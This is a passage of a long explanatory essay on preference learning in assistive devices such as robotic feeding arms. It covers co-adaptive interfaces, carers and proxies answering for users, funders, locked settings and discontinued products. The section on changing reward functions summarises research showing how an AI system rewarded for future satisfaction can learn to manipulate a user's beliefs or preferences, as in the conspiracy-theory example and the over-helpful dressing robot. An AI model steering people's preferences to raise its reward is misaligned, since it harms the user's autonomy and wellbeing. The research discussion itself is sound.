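For example, a feeding arm might stop the fork 4 centimetres short of where the user wants it. For the next bite, the user leans forward 4 centimetres and the arm comes 4 centimetres closer, so the fork is 4 centimetres too close. Both then back off by 4 centimetres, and the fork is 4 centimetres short again. Each correction would be exactly right if the other party stayed still, but because both move, the error never shrinks. If the arm corrects only a quarter of the error each time while the user still corrects all of it, the fork is 1 centimetre too close at the second bite and a quarter of a centimetre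 short at the third.

In *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Madduri (2024) tested how fast a machine should adapt. Fourteen people without motor disorders used the muscles of one forearm to make a cursor follow a moving target. Sixty-four electrodes on the skin recorded the muscle activity, and a program called a decoder turned it into cursor movement. The decoder started each five-minute trial with random values and updated itself about every 20 seconds.

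Each person completed 16 trials. Each update moved the decoder towards the values that best fitted the last 20 seconds, going a quarter of the way in the slow condition and three quarters in the fast condition. Participants' tracking improved significantly more with the slow decoder (p = 0.0001; if speed had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 10,000 such experiments). In pilot tests, a decoder that moved halfway did not differ significantly from the slow one, so the results support avoiding very fast adaptation but don't show that the slowest adaptation is best.

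Participants were learning too. All 14 significantly changed the pattern of muscle activity they used for each direction during trials, and they did better in the second half of the session than in the first. Madduri also estimated each person's control strategy, meaning how their muscles responded to the positions and speeds of the target and cursor. These estimates changed less during trials with the fast decoder, perhaps because that decoder changed too quickly for people to keep up.

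Waggoner (2026) raised a technical objection to that explanation in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, a reply to the results the research team published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. Waggoner argued that the team's estimates can't separate the user's learning from the machine's. When the decoder changes, the cursor reaches different positions, which can alter the estimated strategy even if the user is doing exactly the same thing. Waggoner also proved that a user with a fixed strategy and one whose strategy keeps changing can produce identical estimates.

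The finding that people tracked the target better with a slower decoder still holds, but the objection means that engineers should be cautious about explaining why. Waggoner suggests running longer experiments with less frequent decoder resets, and adding small random changes to the decoder so that researchers can see how the user responds to changes the user did not cause.

A five-minute trial with non-disabled people is also very different from living with a device. In *The Cybathlon BCI race*, Perdikis, Tonin and colleagues (2018) trained two people with severe, long-standing spinal cord injuries to control a character in a racing game by imagining movements. They gave equal importance to training the person, updating the machine and designing the game, and credit this approach for the pair's competition results. With only two participants, the study can't show which part made the difference,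 but it suggests that the user needs to learn as well as the machine.

Madduri also found that changing a penalty in the decoder's settings changed users' measured effort without changing how well they followed the target. An engineer who judged the device only by tracking error would miss this change in effort.

The UW team sees the power to shape users as an opportunity. In Gillam's *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (2026), Sam Burden, a senior researcher on the team, suggests that a rehabilitation interface could help patients make movements that are hard to make on instruction. Patients would probably welcome that, but a system that can change how people move might also change their preferences.

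### When a system changes what its user wants

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts with the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant can follow her earlier preference or her present one, but not both.

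The problem is harder if the assistant can influence which preferences Alice ends up with. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up satisfied with a result that would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

Carroll and colleagues model such cases with a reward function that can change over time, partly because of what the system does. In their simplest example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing, which has a reward of 0. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories at first, so the first one has a reward of −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that has a reward of 100.

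Suppose the system tries to maximise the sum of Bob's rewards, each judged by what he wants at the time. If it shows him conspiracy theories for n steps, the total is

−100 + 100 × (n − 1)

This total is −100 over one step and 0 over two, so the system gains nothing by influencing him. It is 100 over three steps and 800 over ten. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert Bob, although nobody told it to change his mind.

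Someone relearning to dress after a stroke may be annoyed at first if a dressing robot does everything. After a few months, they may have stopped trying to dress themselves and be glad of the help. If the robot is rewarded for the user's satisfaction over the whole year, this later approval can outweigh the first few weeks of annoyance, so the robot learns to do everything. The approval might be what philosophers call an adaptive preference, one that has shrunk to fit the available options.

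The obvious remedy, judging everything by what the person wanted at the start, can trap people in their old preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him that way, even if he later begins to have doubts. Regular retraining may not help, because Bob will confirm that he wants more of the same. A system that keeps asking a user about a preference it helped to create could have the same problem.

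Making a system plan less far ahead removes some of its incentives to influence people, but not all. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks immediately and only later makes people distrust the recommendations, so a system that plans one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible goals for a system whose user can change. All eight could lead to undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be of much use. One of their own proposals lets the system act only if every version of the person would be at least as well off as if it did nothing. In Bob's case, the system could then only do nothing. A strict version of the rule could stop a rehabilitation robot from encouraging exercises that the patient currently hates, even if the patient would later be grateful.

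These cases are invented, so they show that an incentive can exist, but not how often real systems act on it. The assistive learners in earlier examples are at less risk than a system that plans over months, because they choose the motion with the highest estimated reward now. But a system can influence people without any incentive to do so. Trainable hearing aids weren't rewarded for changing users' tastes, yet the volume users settled on depended partly on the starting setting.

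A later paper, *Constructive Alignment* (2026), accepts the problem. It argues that influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and treats changes in preference as something to control rather than as noise in the data. One possible control is a limit on how quickly a system may change people's preferences, which would give users time to notice and object. But this would do little about the dressing robot, whose influence is slow, and it might restrict a good therapist's methods as much as a bad robot's.

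*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) examines what happens when many people use systems that follow their preferences while society changes around them. It warns that a system that holds people strongly to their past preferences will fit their circumstances less and less well. Relying on old answers to avoid influencing users therefore has drawbacks too, particularly for someone whose condition is progressing.

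### Adapting over months and years

Researchers have proposed ways for assistive systems to keep up with change, but have seldom tested them long enough to see much change. *Visual Feedback of Pattern Separability Improves Myoelectric Decoding Performance* (2025) deals with prosthetic arms controlled by muscle signals. It suggests that the arm make frequent small adjustments by itself and the user make larger ones occasionally. To help with the larger adjustments, the system shows users how clearly it can tell their muscle signals apart, so they can change either the signals or the way the arm interprets them.

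This division seems sensible for other devices too. A feeding arm could adjust automatically to small differences in how the user is sitting, but ask before making a lasting change to its speed. The user would answer fewer questions and still know about the changes most likely to matter.

Home studies remain short and small. Kian, Ignatova and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)*, placed a small robot in four people's homes for six weeks to guide them through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. They designed the system for university students with raised anxiety. It stores each user's progress online, so people can resume where they stopped, and researchers can rearrange the activities without visiting. The four home users gave it an average usability score of 87.5 out of 100, compared with 78.9 from 103 people who had tried it in a laboratory.

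The higher score is encouraging, since a robot's novelty is most likely to wear off at home. But four people are too few for a reliable comparison, and those willing to have a robot for six weeks may have already liked robots. Six weeks is also too short for most progressive conditions to change what someone needs from a robot, though it is long enough for them to get bored with it. And a record of which exercises someone has finished does not model how their preferences are changing.

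Software agents that remember their users between tasks face the same problem. A stored note such as "wants large text" doesn't show whether the person's sight is getting worse or they had eye drops that morning. It would help to store the date and reason with each note, let users see and delete the notes, and make notes about temporary needs expire. The agent could also check an old note before relying on it for something expensive or hard to undo.

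Lasting changes in a person's needs sometimes require different hardware. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Robots that Evolve with Us*, asked 15 adults aged 21 to 32 and eight aged 66 to 81 to design a robot that could stay with someone from childhood to old age. Participants combined interchangeable heads, arms, bodies and bases, and could invent new parts. They imagined replacing some parts as the person's life changed but keeping those with sentimental value.

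Modular robots could handle changes that preference learning, or any other software update, can't. For example, a user who loses strength on one side could have a second arm fitted. However, the participants spent 90 minutes imagining these robots and never lived with one. The younger participants had to guess what they would want in old age, and nobody knows whether a manufacturer would still be making compatible parts by then.

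### The case for scheduled reassessment

A learning system provides only part of the continuing reassessment that rehabilitation professionals call for, because it reassesses only what its engineers built it to measure. A visiting therapist can notice that someone has lost weight, moved their bed downstairs or stopped inviting friends to dinner. The therapist can also find out whether a change is likely to last, which users' answers to comparison questions rarely reveal.

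Involving a person can also help when the system may have influenced its user. Asking Bob the same questions again won't reveal lock-in, but someone who knew what he wanted before can ask him what changed his mind. Therapists influence people too, though, and response shift affects what users tell them.

If a therapist reassesses the user every six months and a need can change on any day, the user will wait three months on average. With 5% forgetting and one answer a day, the feeding arm would switch in two weeks. It therefore makes sense to let the system handle small, reversible changes between visits and leave bigger decisions to the therapist's review.

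The system could also tell people when to bring a visit forward. Suppose a user has picked slow about 73% of the time, then picks fast in eight of the next ten comparisons. If their preference had not changed, this would happen by chance less than once in a thousand sets of ten. The arm could ask whether something has changed and offer to contact the therapist, rather than update its estimate without telling the user. The user should be able to decline, since they may just have had a hurried week.

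At the review, the user could try the original settings, the current ones and any that the therapist suggests, without knowing which is which. The user then wouldn't have to rely on memory, much as switching off the implant helped people recall their earlier hearing. If the user prefers the original settings, the system has probably drifted, and the therapist can restore them. If the user prefers the current settings, these may be a better fit, or the user may have got used to them, and the comparison alone won't show which.

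## Whose feedback counts and who can change the system

A therapist who restores a feeding arm's original settings at a review is using a power that the arm's user may not have. Relatives, paid carers, funders and manufacturers also have powers over the arm, and they can use most of them without asking the user. Arrangements vary between products and countries, but a typical division looks like this:

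| Party | Answering questions | Changing settings | Reading the data | Ending use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | If they can work the controls | Only those the maker exposes | Often just a summary | Can refuse the arm |
| Family | Often, as a proxy | Often hold the password | Often, through an app | Can unplug it |
| Paid carers | During visits | Position the arm and plate | If their employer allows it | Can leave it in the cupboard |
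| Clinicians | At assessments | Including some that users can't reach | Usually | Can stop recommending it |
| Funder | No | Indirectly, through conditions | Sometimes, to justify payment | Can refuse to repair or replace it |
| Maker | No, but writes the questions | All of them, through updates | Whatever the arm sends back | Can shut down the service for everyone |

Users can refuse the arm, but they then have to do without it. A carer can end its use much more easily, and Jonathan Ko's carers said they would feed him themselves when he was in a hurry.

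In a care home, the institution also influences how a robot behaves. *Factors that Affect Personalization of Robots for Older Adults* (2024) gives the example of a resident who wants a robot to enter their room in a way that conflicts with the home's rules. Staff might make an exception for a resident they know well, but the robot may have to follow the rules strictly.

### When two people answer the same questions

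Suppose a woman eats lunch with a feeding arm while a carer stands beside her. After some bites, the arm asks which of two approaches was better. She picks the slow one 88% of the time. Her carer, who has two more visits to make, picks it 12% of the time. The carer can reach the tablet more easily and gives three quarters of the answers. The share of answers for the slow approach is then

0.25 × 0.88 + 0.75 × 0.12 = 0.31

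Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the woman prefers the slow approach by about 2 points of reward and her carer prefers the fast one by about 2. The arm infers a difference of ln(0.31/0.69) from their pooled answers, or about 0.8 points in favour of fast, so it speeds up. One person with a mild preference for fast would also choose slow 31% of the time, so the total doesn't show that the two people disagreed.

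Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the standard preference learning methods used to train chatbots treat the people who give feedback as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the information these methods miss "hidden context". In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, who mostly come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot mentions it less. Most students benefit slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to afford college.

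Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned scores rank options by Borda count, the average probability that an option beats the others. With only two options, the one chosen more often wins. Halpern and colleagues explain that with more options, the rule tends to favour compromises that no group strongly objects to. A medium feeding speed might be a fair compromise between two diners, but it makes less sense when only one of the two people is being fed.

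Comparisons also don't record how much is at stake for each person. Suppose one resident and four carers choose between a fast approach and a slow one equally often, and each always picks the option they prefer. The fast approach frightens the resident, which counts as −10 points, and saves each carer a little time, which counts as +1. The resident can only pick the slow approach every time, so the fast one gets 80% of the answers even though its total effect is −10 + 4 = −6.

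Siththaranjan and colleagues address this by estimating a range of possible scores for each option, so that a wide range can reveal disagreement. Their method detected the conflict in chatbot data that mixed two rating goals, without labels showing which goal each rater had followed. In a home with two or three people, recording who gave each answer is simpler. The arm could then estimate a score of +2 for the woman and −2 for her carer, and someone would have to decide how to handle the disagreement.

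### Weighing reasons

In *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025) propose that a robot weigh people's reasons instead of pooling their answers. Their robot tests older adults for frailty, and a patient and a carer may disagree about whether to repeat a test that went wrong. Each person chooses reasons from a list, and each reason gets an importance between 0 and 1.

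In one of their examples, the carer doesn't want to repeat tests because the day is full, with an importance of 0.9. The patient wants an accurate result, with an importance of 0.7. Both options start at a strength of 0.5. The net support for repeating is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, which changes each strength by

0.5 × 0.2²/(1 + 0.2²) ≈ 0.02

The value for repeating the test falls to 0.48 and the value for not repeating it rises to 0.52, so the robot doesn't repeat it. When other patients cancel, the carer lowers the 0.9 to 0.6, and the robot decides to repeat the test.

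Unlike with a pooled score, the patient can see why they lost, but it was because the carer's busy morning had a higher number than the patient's health. If people set these numbers themselves, a patient and carer who understood the system would both claim 1.0 every time. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooled comparisons also give people an incentive to misreport what they want.

The list of reasons also matters. Civit and colleagues tried every combination of reasons, giving each reason equal importance. The robot repeated the test in 1.6% of combinations when the patient wanted a repeat and the carer did not, and in 13.4% when the carer wanted one and the patient did not. Both figures are low largely because a detected risk of falling counts against repeating. The combinations aren't equally likely in practice, and no patients or carers tried the system.

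### Giving carers their due

Carers know things that users may not, and they have interests of their own. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) studied plans for a robot that would fetch nursing-home residents for therapy. They consulted five residents, eight carers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. All the groups agreed that a resident may refuse to go, but every group except the residents wanted the robot to encourage the resident before accepting the refusal.

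Encouragement can be good care. One therapist said that staff always try at least twice, but that it takes a human to notice when a resident is wavering and when there is no chance of persuading them. A robot that can't detect the difference could end up nagging residents, because it can keep asking indefinitely. Carers also worried about residents who wanted to walk back alone, because some can't judge the danger, and one carer said that "in this case, safety comes first".

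Families who live apart have similar worries. In *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies*, participants who were only children considered using sensors to watch over their parents. They valued prompt alerts, but most thought they should respect their parents' wishes. One compared too much monitoring to "being in a boarding school".

It would help to decide who controls which choices before asking anyone for feedback. A carer should be able to stop a hoist when their hand is in the way, and should have a say about a camera that films them at work. The user should decide how quickly to eat. Their choices can still conflict, for example if the user wants an hour for lunch and the carer has to leave after 30 minutes. The system could then show the time limit and let the user choose between eating faster, eating less and continuing alone. If the user chooses to eat faster, the system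 should record that they did so because time was short, so that it doesn't hurry them when the carer can stay.

### How well other people know what a user wants

*Family and professionals underestimate quality of life across diverse cultures* (Crocker, Smith and Skevington, 2015) tested how closely proxies' judgements match people's own. People filled in a World Health Organization questionnaire about themselves, and proxies filled it in about them. Across 1,980 pairs from nine studies in ten countries, the correlation between the two sets of answers ranged from 0.28 for social life to 0.44 for physical quality of life, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

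Proxies also gave lower scores on average, by 3.1 to 4.7 points out of 100 in three of the four areas. These differences are small, so correcting for them would not help much. The larger problem is that proxies often can't tell which people are doing better or worse than average.

The best choice of proxy is unclear. Crocker and colleagues found that relatives judged psychological and environmental quality of life more accurately than professionals did. But in *Agreement Between Proxy-Rated and Self-Reported Quality of Life for Persons With Dementia*, Sakka, Igarashi and colleagues (2020) found that home-care nurses' ratings were closer than relatives' to those of the people with dementia. The people with dementia and their proxies used different questionnaires, which may have affected the comparison.

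The wording of the question seems to affect how proxies rate another person's quality of life. *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives* (Engel, Sokolova and colleagues, 2024) combined 96 studies of people with dementia. When proxies gave their own view of the person's quality of life, their scores differed from the person's by 0.53 standard deviations. When they answered as they thought the person would, the gap was 0.25. Only two of the studies used both wordings, so other differences between studies may partly explain why the second gap was smaller.

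Carers and people with dementia may differ in their views because carers compare the person with how they used to be, while people with dementia tend to compare themselves with their peers. A feeding arm that asks a daughter "Which is better?" invites her own opinion. Asking "Which would your father pick?" instead takes no more effort and should bring her answer closer to his.

Relatives also have trouble predicting specific choices. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a review in which surrogates, the people who decide for a patient, predicted the patient's treatment choices correctly 68% of the time. They were not significantly more accurate when they had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, the evidence came from 16 studies with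 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, and more than 90% of the scenarios involved life-saving or life-sustaining treatment. Relatives may be better at predicting everyday preferences they have observed, such as how a father likes his soup. Engel and colleagues cite evidence that proxies agree with the people they represent more about visible matters, such as mobility, than about feelings.

### Who reads the data

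A relative who never answers a question can still influence the user by reading the arm's records. *Do Older Adults and Their Children Agree* (Berridge, 2019) reports interviews about location tracking, home sensors and web cameras with 18 women who received Meals on Wheels and 10 of their adult children. The children liked each technology more than their mothers did. They also underestimated how well their mothers could understand the technologies and how important it was to involve them in the decision.

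Older people have reason to worry about how their families will use home monitoring data. Participants in *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* feared that children who knew too much would "have the talk with them" about leaving home, and they wanted to be able to turn the monitoring off. *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* (Berridge, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study of dementia care in which sensors and fall detectors led some carers to restrict people's movements and visit them less. In the paper's own survey of 825 American adults, most people of all ages rated each of five controls over such technology as very or extremely important. Products did not offer these controls as standard.

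In the nursing home Zhong and Schmiedel studied, one resident was convinced that anything he told the robot would "remain confidential". Carers mostly agreed, but they wanted the robot to report on residents' physical and mental condition. The robot can't do both, so someone should tell residents what it will report before they start talking to it.

### Why people hold back complaints

Even when users give every answer themselves, they may say what seems safe. *Choice on the menu in residential aged care* reports that residents of Australian care homes held back complaints for fear of retribution. Some residents also worry that too many complaints could lead managers to close the home. Australian standards require homes to encourage complaints, but this evidently has not removed the fear.

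Most of the relatives interviewed for *Relatives' experiences with abuse and neglect in Norwegian nursing homes* feared that staff would punish the resident for criticism, though only a few said this had happened. Fear can stop people from complaining even if retaliation is rare, because a resident who needs help to eat can't easily avoid a staff member they have criticised.

The title *Bring My Scooter So I Can Leave You* (Saxton, Curry and colleagues, 2001) captures the problem for disabled women whose paid or unpaid assistants abused them. The UK government's *Disabled people's experiences of harassment and victimisation* notes that abuse is especially hard to escape when the abuser provides the care. *When technology hurts*, by the British domestic-abuse charity Refuge, describes abusers who withhold assistive technology. One woman's former partner installed cameras at home and dismissed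 her objections by saying they were for her benefit. If such a partner controlled a learning system, he could also change its settings, read its records and answer its questions.

Much milder pressure is enough to make an algorithm learn the wrong preference. Suppose a user prefers a slow approach by 1 point, so would normally pick it 73% of the time. If keeping a waiting carer happy is worth 1.5 points, the user picks slow only 38% of the time when the carer is there, and the arm learns to move fast. Asking some questions in private would reveal the difference, provided the user can answer without the carer's help. Researchers also need to talk to users in private, unlike in the nursing-home study, where a member of staff sat in on the residents' group discussion.

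### Support to decide

Under Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all areas of life. Legal capacity is the right to make decisions that the law recognises. Governments must give disabled people access to the support they need to exercise this right. Safeguards must ensure that this support respects the person's "rights, will and preferences" and is free of conflicts of interest and undue influence.

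In supported decision-making, a supporter helps the person decide but does not decide for them. To help someone choose the speed of a feeding arm, the supporter might demonstrate two speeds when the user is alert, explain the choice in pictures and wait for a nod or a look. The choice is still the user's if the supporter presses the button, so the arm's records should show both who chose and who helped.

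Countries disagree about how far to take this. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention called on governments to replace systems in which someone else decides for a disabled person. If real efforts can't establish what the person wants, the committee says, others should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, not on their own view of the person's best interests. Canada and Australia joined the convention with declarations that preserve substitute decision-making. The convention binds governments, so it doesn't directly entitle anyone to correct a robot that learned from the wrong person.

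Supporters can substitute their own answers for a disabled person's without realising it. In facilitated communication, a helper steadies the hand or arm of a person with little speech while they type. Researchers tested this by showing the helper and the disabled person different pictures, and the typed word matched the picture the helper had seen. A supporter who holds someone's hand over a feeding arm's buttons could influence that person's answer in the same way. One precaution is to show only the user what each button means and to swap the meanings between questions.

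### When a proxy is the main source

Some people can't answer even with good support, but this may change. *Transitions Between Self and Proxy Completion* (Block and Roberts, 2025) examined records of American nursing-home residents' preferences for care and activities. Between two assessments in 2019, the person answering changed for 40,799 residents. In about a third of these cases, the resident took over from a relative or member of staff. Of the residents who took over from relatives, 46.5% had dementia. A system that records "cannot answer" at set-up and never checks again would miss residents who later answer for themselves.

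Engel and colleagues cite evidence that people with mild to moderate dementia can reliably rate their own quality of life. For people who can say less, staff and relatives can combine what they know. *How is autonomy supported for people with dementia* describes how residents, relatives and nursing-home staff discussed who a resident really was, drawing on the person's behaviour, past and daily life. Staff kept asking residents what they wanted so that they wouldn't presume, but the frequent questions tired some residents. One relative thought an educated guess by somebody else gave her mother peace of mind.

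A user's behaviour can show that a proxy is too cautious. According to *Community-engaged intervention mapping for developing the DIGNITY program*, nursing-home staff often see a resident's wish to go outside alone as risky and restrict it, and the resident's distress may then appear as agitation or withdrawal. A robot that learned only from staff would learn the restriction. A feeding arm should stop when the user turns their head away, whatever the proxy said about their appetite, although some users may turn their heads involuntarily.

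An algorithm should treat a proxy's answers differently from a user's. Suppose a daughter's guesses about her father are right 68% of the time, as in the treatment studies, and she says he would want the fast approach. If the arm's algorithm started with no information, it should now assign a 68% probability to her being right. Asking her nine more times adds little, because she will repeat the same guess. But if the algorithm treats all ten answers as independent evidence, that probability rises above 99.9%. If her father then starts choosing the slow approach himself, with each answer 73% reliable, it will take eight of his answers to outweigh hers, whereas one would have been enough if the algorithm had counted her guess only once.

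Researchers have proposed algorithms that use data about incapacitated patients to predict what they would want. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported the idea. However, they wanted to decide how to use the prediction, and some feared that others would use it to deny expensive care.

### What funders pay for and check

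A funder can rule out a whole device, whatever motions the user would prefer it to make. Barak Ventura and colleagues explain that most American insurers limit what they cover. The Department of Veterans Affairs covers more than Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and some disabled people, which concentrates on devices for use in the home. Someone who wants a feeding arm to eat out with friends may therefore have to describe it as a way of eating at home. In a survey published in 2006, about 40% of assistive technology users relied mainly on their own or their family's money to pay for it.

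Funding rules can also determine what a device does. From 2001, Medicare paid for speech-generating devices only if they were dedicated to speech, so manufacturers sold computers with their other functions locked. In 2015, Medicare widened the rule to include devices that can also produce emails and text messages. Until then, users who wanted to write emails could not get that function unlocked through feedback alone, because someone other than Medicare had to pay for it.

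The funder's paperwork may leave out much of what a user says. *Perspectives of Multidisciplinary Professional Teams during Assessment Processes for ATD Selection* describes how two Japanese public centres assessed the same man, who had a spinal cord injury, for a powered wheelchair in a staged application. The paper counts 760 items of information across the two assessments of about two hours each, and half of these items had no place on the forms. Both centres approved the same type of wheelchair, but one specified its seating in detail and the other left that to the supplier. At both centres, a doctor told the man the decision.

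Some funders check whether people use the devices they fund. Medicare keeps paying for a sleep apnoea breathing machine only if records show that, in a 30-day period within the first three months, the patient used it for at least four hours a night on 70% of nights. A similar rule for feeding arms would penalise someone who can feed themselves on good days, or who prefers to have a friend feed them at weekends.

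Funders have a legitimate interest in knowing that the care they pay for is actually provided. A 2016 American law requires states to verify home visits electronically under Medicaid, the public scheme for people on low incomes. The record includes who received the care, who gave it, where, and when it began and ended. Some states use the location of the carer's phone, which also reveals where the disabled person is when the two go to the shops together.

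### Locked settings, repairs and updates

Powered wheelchairs store their acceleration, turning speed and joystick sensitivity in software, and changing these settings often requires a dealer's programming tool. Manufacturers have a reason to lock these settings, since a bad one can tip a chair over. But a user whose tremor gets worse on a Friday evening may have to spend the weekend with a joystick that is too sensitive.

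In 2022 Colorado passed the first American law on the right to repair powered wheelchairs. Since January 2023 the law has required manufacturers to provide owners and independent repairers with parts, software, tools and manuals. Many users need someone else to do the repair, so the law helps them only if a repairer is nearby and someone will pay. It doesn't require insurers to approve repairs quickly.

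An update can also make a working device worse. Suppose a feeding arm's screen highlights one button at a time, moving to the next every second, and the user presses a single switch to select the highlighted button. If an update moves "pause" from second place to twelfth, the user waits ten seconds longer to stop the fork. Someone who taps the screen might not notice the change. Users should be able to postpone such updates or return to the old layout, though manufacturers need a way to fix dangerous faults promptly.

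### When the maker withdraws the product

The maker can discontinue a product that people depend on. Second Sight, an American company, made the Argus II, a retinal implant that gave some blind people a limited form of vision. A camera on a pair of glasses sent images to a wearable processor, which sent signals to electrodes on the retina. More than 350 people received the implant. The company stopped making it in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020. Users whose glasses or processors broke could no longer count on a replacement, and some looked for spare parts among other users and clinics. If an implant stopped working, the user could leave it in the eye or have another operation to remove it.

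Moxie was a robot costing about $800 that talked with children to help them practise social and emotional skills. Some families bought it for autistic children. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing after losing an expected investment. The robot relied on the company's servers for conversation, so children stood to lose it even though the hardware still worked, and most owners could not expect a refund. Embodied then released software that let owners run a replacement server at home, but families had to install an update in time, set up the server and pay for access to a language model.

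Microsoft Soundscape helped blind people find their way by announcing landmarks in audio that seemed to come from each landmark's direction. Microsoft withdrew the app in 2023 and released its code, and others built successors. Barak Ventura and colleagues list the community version among current navigation tools. They note that Microsoft kept Seeing AI, another app for blind people, although both apps had strong support from users. They also report that Toyota spent nearly $300 million on BLAID, a wearable navigation device, and cancelled it before release.

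Whether users could keep using a product depended on what it needed to work. Programmers could revive Soundscape because it ran on ordinary phones. Moxie's owners needed some technical skill and the company's cooperation. The Argus II needed a physical processor, which a software download could not replace.

### Remedies and their limits

Separate profiles would prevent the mistake in the lunch example. The arm would store the woman's answers as hers and treat the carer's answers as guesses about her or statements of the carer's own needs. But a carer in a hurry can answer under the woman's name, and recognising everyone by voice or face to prevent this would mean collecting more data.

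The user could also have a veto. The arm would announce any change that someone else made and let the user undo it with one press, unless the change protected another person from injury. But a veto does little for someone who is afraid to use it, and someone with dementia may not understand the announcement. For either user, an independent advocate could review the changes from time to time and watch how the person reacts at meals.

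Data rights help users find out what others can see about them. European data protection law lets people request the personal data an organisation holds about them. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has also given users of connected products access to the data their products generate. But the Act defines a user by ownership or contract, so this right may belong to a son who bought a feeding robot rather than to the mother it feeds. She can still request her personal data under data protection law, if she knows the data exist.

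Publishing the code lets other people maintain a product, but volunteers can lose interest, and they may not be able to test whether a feeding arm is still safe after they change its code. Requiring manufacturers to keep products working would go further. Since January 2025, EU rules have required medical device manufacturers to give notice, normally six months ahead, if they expect an interruption in supply that could cause serious harm. They must notify authorities, health institutions and professionals, but they can still stop making the device.

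A bankrupt company can't pay for repairs, so the money has to be set aside while the company is still selling the product. The Argus II cost about $150,000, so setting aside two per cent of the price of each of 350 implants would have raised about $1 million. That might have paid for spare glasses and processors, but it would not have paid engineers to support the implant for the rest of its users' lives. A larger levy would have made an expensive device harder to get.

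## Whether stated preferences are a good guide to benefit

Suppose a feeding arm stays in service, learns only from the person it feeds and asks its questions in private, and the person's needs don't change. The arm can then find out exactly what they prefer. But preference learning also assumes that getting what they prefer will do them good, and philosophers have doubted this even for people who answer freely.

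### Preferences that shrink to fit

Suppose a woman has relied on 15-minute care visits for ten years. Her carers only had time to give her half a sandwich and a few sips of tea, and she learned not to hope for more. A robot now offers to feed her for as long as she likes. When it asks her to choose between a five-minute snack and a forty-minute meal, she sincerely chooses the snack every time, even though nobody is rushing her.

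Her choice may be an adaptive preference, meaning that she has come to want only what those short visits allow. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), compared such preferences to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting hardship often learn to want little because it makes life bearable, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of how well off they are. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum concluded that justice depends on what people are able to do, and not only on whether they are happy with their circumstances. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, philosophers often cite adaptive preferences as a reason not to equate wellbeing with happiness.

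The woman may also have good reasons to choose the snack. Long meals may tire her, or she may want to get back to the radio. Whatever her reason, the robot would record the same answers and infer the same reward function. Asking her another hundred times would make the robot more certain of what she picks without showing why.

### What disabled people say about their own lives

The idea of adaptive preferences can also become an excuse for ignoring people. Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, challenged its use against disabled people who say they are content. If a blind woman says she likes her life and would not want a cure, a sceptic can reply that she has merely adapted. Her sincerity doesn't refute this, because people who have adapted are sincere too. But the sceptic needs an independent reason to think that blindness has made her life worse, and whether it has is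 what they disagree about.

Outsiders tend to expect disabled people's lives to be worse than disabled people report. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% described their quality of life as good or excellent, although most observers would think their daily lives undesirable. Koch (2000), in *The illusion of paradox*, disputed calling this a paradox, since it is one only to someone who expected the observers to be right.

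Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, gives a starker comparison. Of people with high-level quadriplegia, 86% rated their quality of life as average or better, but only 17% of emergency staff expected life with such an injury to be that good. Gill produced the list with Not Dead Yet, a group that campaigns against assisted suicide, so its purpose was to persuade. Still, the gap is very large, and proxies also tend to give low scores.

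These figures are good evidence against overruling people about whether their lives are worth living, but they don't show that every preference is a good guide to benefit. Nearly half of the people Albrecht and Devlieger studied did not report a good or excellent quality of life, and someone who has a good life can still have terrible home care.

It also matters whether people have experienced what they are judging. The blind woman knows what it is like to be blind, and the emergency staff were guessing about a life they had never led. The woman with the short care visits is an authority on her own life, but when she turns down an unhurried meal she is guessing too, because she hasn't had one for ten years.

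The political philosopher Jessica Begon distinguishes two meanings of "adaptive preference". One is a preference that is a poor guide to the person's own interests. The other is a poor guide to what society owes them, and someone can have this kind without being irrational. The woman may be right that a snack suits her, but her council still shouldn't treat her answer as proof that 15 minutes of care is enough, for her or for anyone else.

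### When outside judgement is warranted

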